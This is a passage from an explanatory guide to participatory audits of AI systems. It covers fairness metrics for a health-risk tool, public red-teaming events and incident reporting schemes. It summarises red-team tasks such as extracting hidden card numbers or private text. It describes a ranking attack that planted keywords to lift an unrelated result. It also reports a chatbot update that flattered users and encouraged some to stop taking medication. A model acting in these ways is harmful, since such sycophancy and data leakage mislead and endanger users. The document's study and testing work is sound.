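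For their top harm, participants proposed comparing the average SPARRA score of patients with low resource access with the average for everyone else. SPARRA would pass if the averages matched. However, matching averages can be wrong when the groups' actual risks differ. Suppose 20% of patients with low resource access and 10% of the others will need emergency care, and the average predicted risk is 12% in both groups. SPARRA would pass even though it badly underestimates the risk of patients with low resource access. A better measure would compare predicted with actual admissions within each group.

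A second obstacle was missing data. Participants wanted to use income or employment status to identify patients with little access to resources, but SPARRA's data include neither. The audit could still recommend that the health service collect this information, or test a cruder substitute and describe its weaknesses.

It helps to start with the complaint in ordinary words and then ask, "Out of whom?" The answer gives the bottom number of the fraction, where most mistakes occur. The table covers the most common cases.

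| The worry | The measure | What the auditors need to know |
|---|---|---|
| "It misses people like me" | Miss rate: true cases the system didn't flag ÷ all true cases | Who had the condition, including people the system didn't flag |
| "It flags people like me for nothing" | False-alarm rate: people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone without the condition | Who didn't have the condition |
| "When it flags people like me, it's usually wrong" | Positive predictive value: true cases among those flagged ÷ everyone flagged | What happened to the people it flagged |
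| "It underestimates how ill we are" | Average predicted risk compared with the share who fell ill | Scores and later outcomes |
| "People like me never appear in the results" | Share of the top ten results, compared with the share of all relevant items | Which items are relevant, and whom they concern |

Auditors usually compare these figures between groups. *Exploring Bias and Prediction Metrics to Characterise the Fairness of Machine Learning* (2024), a review of measures for public health, uses the term "equalized odds" for comparable miss rates and false-alarm rates across groups, and "predictive parity" for the same positive predictive value across groups.

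An imperfect system generally can't satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity when the condition is more common in one group. For example, suppose a tool misses 20% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in each of two groups of 1,000. In a group with 200 true cases, it flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, so two-thirds of its flags are right. In a group with 50 true cases, it flags 40 of them and 95 healthy people, so only about 30% are right. The tool has equalized odds because its error rates are the same in both groups, but it lacks predictive parity because its flags are less reliable in the second. Which criterion matters more depends on how misses and false alarms affect people's lives, and participants are well placed to judge that.

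### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A health service uses a screening tool to decide which patients should have a full assessment for a serious illness. Participants fear that the tool misses people who answer its questions in a second language. The auditors find 100 patients who had the illness and check which of them the tool failed to flag.

| Group | True cases | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
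|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language speakers | 20 | 8 | 40% | about 22 to 61% |
| Everyone else | 80 | 12 | 15% | about 9 to 24% |

The miss rate is the number of missed cases divided by the number of true cases, so 8 ÷ 20 = 40%. This calculation leaves out healthy patients. Reporting instead that the tool was "wrong about 8 of our 600 second-language patients" would make the same eight misses look trivial.

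The interval shows how uncertain the rate is. With only 20 true cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in five to three in five. If auditors repeated the exercise many times with new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The slight overlap between the two intervals, from 22% to 24%, doesn't rule out a real difference, though people often assume it does. The relevant quantity is the gap between the groups, which is 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 47. The data therefore suggest that the tool does miss more second-language speakers, but they can't show whether the problem is modest or enormous.

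The more concerns the auditors test, the more likely they are to find a gap by chance. If they made seven independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one apparent gap even if the tool treated everyone alike (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). The audit report should therefore list every comparison, including those that showed no gap.

The auditors next need mainly more true cases among second-language speakers. To estimate a miss rate near 40% to within about 10 points either way, they need roughly 90 cases in all, 70 more than they have. If one patient in twenty has the illness, they would have to follow up about 1,400 more second-language patients. Pooling records from several clinics would be quicker than waiting for new cases.

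The auditors should also ask how anyone found out who was ill. If only the patients whom the tool flagged had a full assessment, nobody would know which ill patients it missed. The surest check is to assess a random sample of the patients it cleared, in both groups. The auditors also need the false-alarm rates, because a tool can avoid every miss by flagging everybody.

Finally, someone should read the eight missed files with people who speak the languages concerned. A question may translate badly, or relatives may have answered for the patient. It may also be that most of the eight attended one clinic with faulty equipment, in which case language isn't the cause. Repeating the questions with an interpreter would help distinguish these explanations.

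### Judging the result and writing it up

Participants in the SPARRA workshops wanted to set the threshold at which a system passes. They should do so before seeing the figures. Suppose the participants in the screening example had set the limit at a gap of 10 percentage points. The best estimate, 25 points, is over the limit, but the interval runs from 5 to 47, so the true gap could be above or below the limit.

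In the CHI study, participants felt constrained by the choice between pass and fail, and suggested a third option for impacts that fit neither. The workbench announcement still describes a pass or fail grade. A convenor can allow a third verdict anyway and ask people to explain why they chose it. The group needs more data if people say there aren't enough cases, or a discussion about priorities if they say the system helps some of them and hurts others.

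An uncertain verdict doesn't have to mean inaction. The health service could send all second-language patients for a full assessment while it collects more cases, if it has the staff. The report might then say:

> Participants feared that the tool misses people who answer in a second language. It missed 8 of the 20 ill patients who did so, and 12 of the 80 other ill patients. The gap is probably real, but we can't yet tell how large it is. Ten participants want a human assessment for every second-language patient until the service has checked 70 more cases. Two disagree because this would lengthen the waiting list for everyone.

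That is short enough for a busy official to read, and each sentence can be checked or answered. An appendix should hold the definitions, the other comparisons and the harms that nobody could test.

### Auditing a search ranking

Rankings are harder to audit than yes-or-no predictions because there is often no single correct order. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held with 21 people in November and December 2025, also with PHAWM funding. In each two-and-a-half-hour workshop, participants first discussed TikTok in light of the EU's rules for large platforms, watched a Wikipedia search for "chemist", and wrote down what mattered to them in search results. Relevance came up most often, followed by freedom from bias.

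They then did four tasks on a search system that the researchers had built from a copy of English Wikipedia:

1. They searched for "famous doctor" with BM25, a method that matches keywords. The results were deliberately poor.
2. They repeated the search with MonoT5, a neural model that reorders BM25's top 100 results by meaning, and got mostly biographies.
3. They used a version that let them switch between the two methods, filter pages and turn on an "auto-fairness" function, which evened out the groups in the results.
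4. They searched for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller, without knowing that the researchers had tampered with one result.

After each task, participants marked problems on the results and on a diagram of the system. At the end, they linked the features they cared about to wider consequences.

The second task shows what users can add to a technical test. Search engineers often use NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant results near the top and equals 1 when the order is ideal. For the query "famous doctor", BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1. Participants also thought MonoT5 was much better, but one wrote, "All dead? All men?", and noted that most of the doctors were European. NDCG can't detect this skew because each of those biographies is relevant.

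Rezk and colleagues sorted the participants' concerns into four groups. **Epistemic** concerns are about what people know or believe, and include misinformation and misplaced trust. **Representational** concerns are about who appears and who is missing. **Infrastructural** concerns include hidden sources, a lack of ways to complain and the power of a few companies. **Downstream social** concerns include polarisation and reinforced stereotypes. Participants raised these concerns in discussion, and the workshops didn't measure whether any of the effects occur.

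The third task gave participants more information, but many of them found the controls too weak. One compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". This participant was right, because MonoT5 only reorders the 100 pages that BM25 supplies. If BM25 leaves out most of the women doctors, reordering can't add them.

The fourth task was the least encouraging. The researchers had added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of an unrelated biography. This exploited a weakness in MonoT5 and lifted the biography from 17th place into the top five. Participants accepted the results as genuine and grew suspicious only after facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

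Rezk and colleagues attribute this to the trust that MonoT5 had earned in the earlier tasks. This is plausible, but every group saw MonoT5 do well before seeing a manipulated ranking, so people might have missed the strange biography even without that trust. A stronger test would give half the participants the manipulated page first. Planting a few known errors is still a good idea in any audit, because the share that participants catch shows how much confidence to place in an audit that finds no problems.

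### How these audits go wrong

The search workshops also show the risk of leading prompts. Before the tasks, facilitators showed participants the "chemist" search, whose results lacked gender and ethnic diversity. When participants then found too many European men among the famous doctors, they may have been applying what they had just learned. Their observation is still correct if the names support it, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed the imbalance without help. Yet without prompting, they missed the planted page. Facilitators can address this by starting with an open question, recording what people say before and after each hint, and including some results with nothing wrong.

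An audit can miss harms if it recruits the wrong people. Rezk and colleagues advertised on a university campus and asked applicants to express an interest in the topic, and 17 of the 21 participants were under 35. The SPARRA team did better. It chose 12 people aged 20 to 74 from 96 applicants, gave priority to under-represented groups and paid participants £40 per workshop, but only nine came to the third workshop.

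The Eticas Foundation's broader criticism is that end-user audits and bounty contests shift the burden of auditing onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case. They also exclude people with poor digital access. The objection is fair when people are just given a web tool and expected to report back, but it is weaker when a facilitator helps with the measures, an analyst does the calculations, and people can take part on paper or by phone.

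Experts can also decide the outcome of an audit by choosing what to measure. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports a fairness check on 62,285 hospital records. The miss rate ranged from 37.2% for Asian patients to 40.5% for those whose race was recorded as other or unknown. The model passed because the developers had allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points. But it missed about two in five high-risk patients in every racial group, and a patient might reasonably care more about that than about the gap. The check covered race, age, gender and insurance, so it couldn't have found a disparity by patients' language.

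The developers also set the model's cut-off score by Youden's rule, which gives equal weight to a percentage point of misses and a percentage point of false alarms. Patients may disagree with that weighting, particularly when a false alarm leads to an extra phone call and a miss leads to an ambulance. They can say how many unnecessary calls they would accept to prevent one missed emergency without knowing the rule's name.

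The hardest problem to solve is a lack of ground truth, a trustworthy record of the right answers. Sometimes auditors can't get this record. Responsible AI UK's *PHAWM*, a page by the project's funder, says that experts have already found bias in SPARRA but that the detailed data aren't public, which hampers participatory audits. Using the system can also change the record. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that a GP who sees a high SPARRA score may give the patient extra care. If that care keeps the patient out of hospital, her high score looks like a false alarm in the data, and an updated model may underestimate the risk of patients like her.

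One remedy is to withhold scores for a random group of patients and see what happens to them. The paper argues that this would probably do little harm with SPARRA, which predicts a year ahead, but would be much riskier with a sepsis detection tool, because a delay can hurt a patient at once. Patients should have a say in whether to run such a test, since they bear the risk.

With SAM, even specialists disagree about the right answer, so an audit can compare SAM's rate of agreement with each specialist to the specialists' rate of agreement with one another. If two psychologists agree on only 70% of children, a claim that SAM is "90% accurate" is hard to interpret without knowing whose judgments were treated as correct.

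## Testing chatbots and other generative systems with the public

People normally disagree about the right answer from a chatbot. A screening tool either flags a patient or doesn't, so it can make only two kinds of mistake, and auditors can count both. But suppose the benefits agency adds a chatbot, and a claimant asks whether her payments will change if her adult son moves back in. Many replies would be acceptable, and the chatbot may word its reply differently each time she asks. One reply might state the rule correctly but sound so accusatory that she stops claiming, while a caseworker testing the chatbot might see nothing wrong with that reply.

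Testers therefore have to choose which requests to try, how often to repeat them, who judges the replies and what to do when the judges disagree. In a public red-teaming event, organisers set tasks and a large group spends a few hours or days trying to make a system fail. In a community test, people who share a language, a job or a public service write the questions and criteria themselves, then repeat the test as the system changes.

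| | Public red-teaming event | Community test |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Anyone who signs up, or specialists whom the organisers invite | People who already depend on the system or know the subject |
| Tasks | Organisers write them beforehand | Members write them, often from their own bad experiences |
| Grading | Judges decide, or software checks for a set result | Members apply criteria they agreed |
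| Disagreement | The judges' ruling usually stands | Members can record several verdicts or rewrite the question |
| Numbers | How often people who tried to cause failures succeeded | How often the system fails the community's own questions |

### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

In August 2023, more than 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make eight language models produce unwanted outputs. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, White House official Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers also sought participants from outside the usual convention crowd, and their Business Wire announcement, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, reports that 220 community college students took part.

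Each participant had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks on a *Jeopardy*-style board, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Seven judges scored the results. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list the tasks, which included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, state a false fact about the law, or make a claim based on a demographic stereotype. For several misinformation tasks, the falsehood had to be one that judges could check on Wikipedia. This requirement makes grading quicker and more consistent, but it excludes errors on subjects Wikipedia doesn't cover, such as a local benefit rule.

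The three top scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Participants held 2,350 conversations on the credit card task but only 275 on false information about citizens' rights. They probably chose tasks they expected to score on or enjoy, so the amount of testing each risk received is a poor measure of how serious it is.

Judges accepted 2,702 attempts as successful. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) correctly reports this as 15.5% of conversations, of which there were 17,469. But participants submitted only 6,384 conversations for grading, and judges accepted 42% of those. The 15.5% figure is lower because it also counts conversations that people abandoned, not just attempts they thought had worked. The slides give 45.39%, which would fit a total of about 5,950 submissions, perhaps because the judges hadn't graded them all.

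The models were fairly hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. The organisers' report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that the most successful strategies were hard to tell from ordinary use. A person who sounded confident about a subject could get a model to agree with a mistake. Ordinary users do this by accident, which is a good reason to involve them in testing.

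The report also explains why nobody should treat 15.5% as the failure rate of a particular chatbot. The data didn't identify which company's model produced each answer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection. All of these models are now old.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how DEF CON changed the format in 2024, moving from hunting for one-off prompts towards a more realistic evaluation of a model. A panel from the Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, and an affiliated safety body reviewed participants' reports. *To Err is AI* (2024) recounts that volunteers took the participants' side and helped them revise weak reports into an acceptable form. Participants could therefore contest a verdict, although people connected to the developer still judged the reports about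 its model.

### Exercises run with governments

Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the first DEF CON exercise, then took the idea to governments. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three exercises from late 2024. The first was a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which any adult living in the United States could enrol online. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

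The organisers chose the team for a second, in-person exercise from the 30 highest scorers. That probably gave them better attackers, but selecting for skill also makes a team less like the people who will use the product. The team tested office software and then judged whether the government's list of AI risks was a useful guide to testing. Asking participants to judge the list is sensible because a poor one limits what an exercise can find.

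Kennedy and colleagues argue that companies' own red teams are often too uniform and favour the developer's idea of harm, while general lists of risks don't fit local norms. Public exercises could help with both problems and support small companies that can't afford their own red team. But the paper doesn't compare public and in-house teams on the same system, so it can't show how much public testing adds.

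The third exercise was in Singapore, where harm depended heavily on language and culture. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked testers to look for stereotypes in four models' answers in English and regional languages. According to IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 specialists from nine Asian countries took part, with expertise in fields such as language and culture. The trade magazine Campaign Asia reports that more than 300 people also took part online.

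In the second Singapore exercise, in January 2026, IMDA switched from testing for stereotypes to testing for leaks of private data. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 testers from 14 countries. Partner institutes nominated them, so the general public couldn't join this government exercise. After some training, the testers spent three hours on seven simulated applications in English and the same seven in a regional language. Each application hid a piece of text, and testers scored by extracting it. Software can check that without a human judge, so there is almost no disagreement about grading. This method wouldn't work for stereotypes, because software can't check whether a joke is insulting by looking for hidden text.

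The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with IMDA's technical categories put into general terms.

| Weakness the testers exploited | English | Regional languages (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognise what a request was really for | 48% | 59% |
| Mishandling unusual forms of text | 22% | 53% |
| Deferring to authority, politeness or social norms | 38% | 26% |
| Putting a new task ahead of safety instructions | 46% | 47% |

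The applications were much weaker in regional languages on one measure but stronger on another, so the results don't support a general claim that AI is less safe in those languages. The averages also hide differences between languages such as Khmer and Japanese. Since the same people attempted the same seven challenges twice, some may have reused what they learned the first time.

IMDA also found that the same request could leak data on one attempt but not on the next. One attempt without a leak is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. If a request causes a leak one time in five, someone who tries it three times has about an even chance of seeing no leak (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

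The UK's AI Security Institute held a much larger open challenge in March and April 2025. According to its partner Gray Swan (2025), people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. This is about 3.4% of attempts, compared with 15.5% of conversations at DEF CON. The lower figure doesn't prove that models had become safer, because the tasks, the models and the unit of counting all differed.

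### Whose judgement a test serves

Public feedback can be instrumental or deliberative. Instrumental feedback helps the developer improve the system by turning a broad worry into something engineers can use, such as a set of failed conversations or a new rule for the model. Deliberative feedback helps people judge the system for themselves, including whether anyone should use it for a given job, and gives them grounds to challenge those who run it.

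The practical argument for instrumental feedback is that one good report could lead to a repair that protects everyone who uses the benefits chatbot. Most of these people will never attend a test, and many want only that the chatbot not harm them. But the developer decides which reports matter. Participants give the developer their work and data for free, and they may never learn what happened to their reports.

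Deliberative feedback can address objections that don't fit in a fault report. For example, a claimant may think the agency should hire more telephone staff instead of using a chatbot, and making the chatbot more accurate wouldn't resolve her objection. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) presents public participation as a way to build awareness of how generative systems fail and to put community concerns at the centre. An event in Greenwood, Tulsa, in February 2024 combined red-teaming with exploring how people might use AI in important areas of Black life.

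This takes longer and may leave the system unchanged. Beginners also need time to learn what they are looking at, and 50 minutes in front of a scoreboard probably isn't enough.

One event can serve both purposes if the organisers plan for it. Testers of the benefits chatbot could spend the morning looking for wrong answers and the afternoon discussing which questions, if any, the agency should let a chatbot answer. The organisers would send the wrong answers to the developer and publish the discussion, including any calls to withdraw the chatbot.

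### MonitrLLM and users' own tasks

Outside such events, most people use a chatbot to get something done. MonitrLLM, an open-source browser extension, lets a group collect its members' ordinary conversations with ChatGPT and record whether each one worked. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) tried it for two weeks with 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States. They recruited the students through course announcements and offered a raffle for gift cards.

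The students used ChatGPT as usual and submitted conversations they thought worth reflecting on, whether good or bad. On a short form, they described what they had wanted and how it went, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They included a link to the full conversation and could delete a report at any time. The researchers received 206 reports and could analyse 194.

Two researchers independently classified every conversation, reading the student's purpose and comments before the transcript, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They counted a failure only when the student's comments or rating indicated that the conversation hadn't met the goal. So the students decided whether ChatGPT had helped them, and the researchers tried to work out what had gone wrong.

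By this standard, 45 of the 194 conversations (about 23%) failed, even though the average satisfaction rating was 4.19. Successful conversations averaged 4.54 and failed ones 3.02. One student rated a long conversation 4 and called the answers helpful, but added that about 10% of the content was inaccurate, which neither the rating nor the transcript alone would have revealed.

The most common failure was that ChatGPT misunderstood the request, which happened in 15 conversations. In another ten, repeated attempts never led to a usable answer. Students reported factual errors in only seven, though they could report only errors they noticed. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) could easily miss the first two problems because its questions are usually clear and it often allows only one reply. However, Ojewale and colleagues didn't run a benchmark on the same tasks, so their results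 are more direct evidence of what users' comments add to ratings and transcripts than of what benchmarks miss.

Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for conversations with a single exchange. A long conversation was more often a sign of trouble here, although companies might take it as a sign of interest. Harder tasks also take more exchanges, so cutting conversations short wouldn't necessarily make them more successful.

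The 23% figure applies only to conversations that students chose to submit. The 194 reports came from 25 people, so a few frequent reporters could have strongly affected the results. The researchers wrote the form and the failure categories, and they acknowledge that this falls short of their aim of letting a community set its own questions. Other groups can adapt the form and run the software on their own computers, but they would still need to agree on who owns the data and who must act on it.

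### Testing for cultural errors in Hawai'i

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and they are adopting AI quickly. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops in March 2025 with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O'ahu, one of which offers teaching in Hawaiian. A local education organisation helped recruit the participants, who each received a $40 gift card.

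The educators looked at real AI outputs, including a maths puzzle about children picking pineapples. Most found the puzzle offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the islands' colonisation. The puzzle also works only if one child picked 4.8 pineapples. An ordinary check of the maths would have found that fault but not the offensive content, and a school would want to catch both.

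Participants described five kinds of misrepresentation:

- plain errors, such as mixing up two traditional stories about Maui
- shallow references to Hawaiian culture
- history that favours Western accounts and omits Hawaiian ones
- images that show everyone in Hawai'i as Polynesian
- Hawaiian culture shown as a thing of the past

Half of the educators said they had come across bias in AI-generated material before. The facilitators had opened with a presentation on AI's uses and biases and had chosen some of the examples for their flaws. The list of problems therefore doesn't show how often each one occurs, but it is useful for deciding what to test.

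A test with one correct answer per question would often fail here. Traditional stories and proverbs vary with the person telling them, so participants wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person. They sketched tools that would trace this line of teachers, show which viewpoints an answer included, and flag harmful content. Zhao and colleagues combined these ideas into a design for a browser extension with a shared database of reports that the community would host. They didn't build a working version, so nobody knows yet whether teachers would have time to use it.

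Members of the same community didn't always agree or have the relevant expertise. Some participants saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle. Others had never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp that one of the images misrepresented. The proposed tool would send uncertain cases to more experienced members. That is better than a majority vote among people who don't recognise the object, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the experts. The workshops also disagreed about who should have that power. One favoured oversight by state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

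### Writing and maintaining a community test

Neither project produced a complete community test, but both suggest what one should contain. The table shows a possible test item for the benefits chatbot.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | A claimant asks whether her payments will change if her adult son moves in |
| Why it is there | Three members received conflicting answers |
| What a good answer does | States the rule, names the right form and explains how to reach a person |
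| What a good answer avoids | Suggesting that she has done something wrong |
| The judges | Two claimants and a welfare adviser, who mark the answers separately |
| Repeats | Ten times in each language that members use |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if the rules change |

Knowing why an item was included helps later members decide whether to keep it. The adviser can settle what the rule is, but she shouldn't overrule claimants about whether an answer sounds like an accusation. If the claimants disagree about tone, the group can report that all ten answers were accurate and that one of the two claimants found four of them threatening. This is more useful to the agency than a single score of 80%.

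Members have to update the test regularly by removing outdated questions and adding new ones, and run it again whenever the agency changes the chatbot. Keeping a core set of questions the same lets them compare results over time. The group should also keep some questions private, because a developer could tune the chatbot to pass the published ones without improving its other answers.

With this procedure, the group can calculate a failure rate because it knows how many times it asked each question. But the rate applies only to the questions in the test. If members chose questions that had caused trouble before, the chatbot will probably fail more often in the test than it does with claimants in general.

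### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The figures in this example are invented. Volunteers look for wrong answers from a benefits chatbot in spring and again in autumn. Each time, reviewers also check 1,000 real conversations, which they choose at random after removing personal details.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 20 | 60 |
| Questions they tried | 400 | 1,500 |
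| Wrong answers they found | 40 | 90 |
| Share of their questions answered wrongly | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong answers in 1,000 real conversations | 20 (2%) | 40 (4%) |

Wrong answers to real claimants doubled, even though the share of volunteers' questions that the chatbot got wrong fell from 10% to 6%. This could happen if the agency fixed the faults that volunteers had reported in spring, but a later rule change made the chatbot's answer to a common question wrong. The agency could cite the lower share as evidence that the chatbot had improved, while a campaigner could say it had become worse because volunteers found more than twice as many wrong answers.

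Three times as many volunteers took part in autumn, which partly explains the higher count. Dividing the count by the number of questions corrects for this, but red-teamers' questions aren't a representative sample of ordinary cases. Only the 1,000 randomly chosen conversations can provide an estimate of how often claimants get a wrong answer.

Readers can also easily mistake a percentage of failures for a failure rate. Campaign Asia reports that 86.1% of the bias incidents in Singapore's 2024 exercise took only one prompt. That figure covers only the cases where testers found bias, so it doesn't show what share of all prompts produced it.

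To get a rate from MonitrLLM, Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding an option to collect a random share of conversations alongside the ones people choose to report. Participants would have to agree beforehand, since the sample may include conversations they would rather keep private.

Agencies should act on some failures however rare they are. If a volunteer gets the chatbot to reveal another claimant's address even once, the agency should stop the leak before working out how common it is.

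## Collecting and analysing reports from people affected by a system in use

Once a system is in use, thousands of people run into its faults without looking for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged some of them to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the users had found a fault the company's own testing had missed. But social media works best for faults that affect nearly everyone and make funny or shocking posts, so a complaint about a wrong answer on housing benefit is unlikely to spread.

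Dai and colleagues propose a more orderly version, aggregated individual reporting. People report specific experiences with one named system, someone pools the reports over time, and a pattern in them triggers action, such as an inquiry. A single claimant's report that the fraud score picked her for no reason proves little, but forty such reports from people who had recently moved house would suggest that the software mishandles changes of address. Unlike a testing event, the scheme stays open as long as the system runs, and unlike a formal appeal, a report doesn't ask anyone to change the decision made about the person reporting. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

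### Side-effect reports, complaints and incident databases

Medicine has used this approach for decades. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination. Officials look for illnesses reported unusually often after a particular vaccine and investigate those, without trying to prove that the vaccine caused each illness. The table compares VAERS with other systems, drawing mainly on the survey in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues.

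| System | Who reports | What happens to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| VAERS (vaccines) | Patients by choice; manufacturers and health professionals under a duty | Officials look for unusual patterns |
| FAERS (drugs) | Manufacturers under a duty; doctors and patients by choice | The regulator looks for unexpected risks |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Aviation staff by choice, with protection from penalties | NASA releases anonymised reports |
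| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complaints | Any customer | The bank must answer each complaint |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from news stories | Editors sort and publish them |

Bank customers who complain get replies, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from analysing the complaints together. Academics who did analyse them together found worrying trends, so the data could have supported more than individual replies.

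AI incident databases catalogue events involving any AI system, such as a police force using face recognition that its city had banned. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to figures in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they can't show how often a particular system fails, because nobody knows how many uses went unreported.

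*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how readily people report harm. Suppose use of a chatbot doubles, harm per conversation halves, and press attention makes people twice as likely to report harm. The number of reports doubles (2 × ½ × 2), although each conversation has become safer.

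Even the entries aren't comparable, because one may cover a single person and another many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. But three of the 12 were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so the 12 entries represented an estimated total of about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) concludes from more than 750 incidents that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable.

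The databases also depend heavily on journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that every report came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that none contained a child's own account. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that a newspaper would cover.

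New laws won't fill this gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues describe incident-reporting duties in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, but these fall on the organisations that supply or operate AI, and none requires authorities to publish the reports. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to give users a channel for reporting problems (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

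### Designing a reporting scheme

The organisation running the scheme has to decide who may report. Accepting reports from a wider range of people usually brings in facts that would otherwise be missed. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families also identified some. A scheme for a fraud score could accept reports from claimants, relatives, caseworkers and advice workers. The form should record the reporter's role and the case concerned, so that several reports about one claimant aren't counted as separate cases.

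The questions on a reporting form limit what anyone can learn from the reports. A form that collects only age, sex and ethnicity can show that one group reports unusually often, but it can't show what went wrong. A form with only a free-text box can show what went wrong, but not whether one group reports unusually often. It makes sense to start with an open question, so that the scheme can catch problems nobody predicted, and then add a few tick-boxes. The number should be small because every extra question will probably put some people off.

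Sources disagree somewhat about how wide a range of events to invite reports on. Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of serious events, since vague criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends a clear definition, but one broad enough to include unforeseen risks. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise in which developers must report a short list of severe events and everyone else can report less serious problems voluntarily.

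Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting. A claimant who fears that complaining will bring another investigation may prefer anonymity. But if she reports anonymously, nobody can ask her a question, look up her score or tell whether she has reported before. A confidential scheme run by an advice charity may suit her better, because the charity can hold her name and pass on only the details she agrees to share. A published report about a wheelchair user in a small village could still identify her even if it leaves out her name.

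Caseworkers need a different kind of protection. A caseworker who stopped someone's payments without checking the score might admit it to help prevent a repeat, but not if she could lose her job for doing so. Claimants, however, may want someone held responsible. Wei and Heim found that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, and suggest separate systems.

The choice of analyst involves a similar trade-off. An agency that analyses its own reports can check them against its records and fix faults quickly, but it can also ignore them. An outside group can bring in the press or lawyers, but it may know only what the reports contain, and it needs money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a defunct browser extension, as an example of how outside auditing tools disappear.

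The scheme should state beforehand what pattern of reports will trigger an inquiry, who will conduct it and when they will publish the result. Otherwise reports accumulate without being acted on. Mozilla used RegretsReporter to collect examples of recommended YouTube videos that users regretted watching, and found that the problem was worst for non-English speakers. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which pools pay data from rideshare drivers, had a clearer effect. Dai and colleagues report that its figures helped drivers to organise and contributed directly to legislation.

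### Testing whether one group reports too often

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, provide a statistical test for one important pattern, in which a system harms some group more often than average. The test compares the group's share of the reports with its share of the users. The two are related as follows:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative harm × relative reporting

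A group's number of reports per user, divided by the average for all users, equals its relative harm multiplied by its relative reporting. Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group sends per case of harm, also divided by the average. Analysts can calculate reports per user if they know how many users belong to each group, which an outside organisation may have to get from the operator. They can't separate relative harm from relative reporting using reports alone.

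Suppose disabled people are 10% of a benefits chatbot's users and send 9 of the first 30 reports of wrong answers. If they were harmed and reported at the same rate as everyone else, we would expect 3 reports from them. The probability of 9 or more would be about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation for the excess.

But perhaps a disability charity has told its members about the reporting form. If disabled users report twice as readily as others, their expected share with equal harm is

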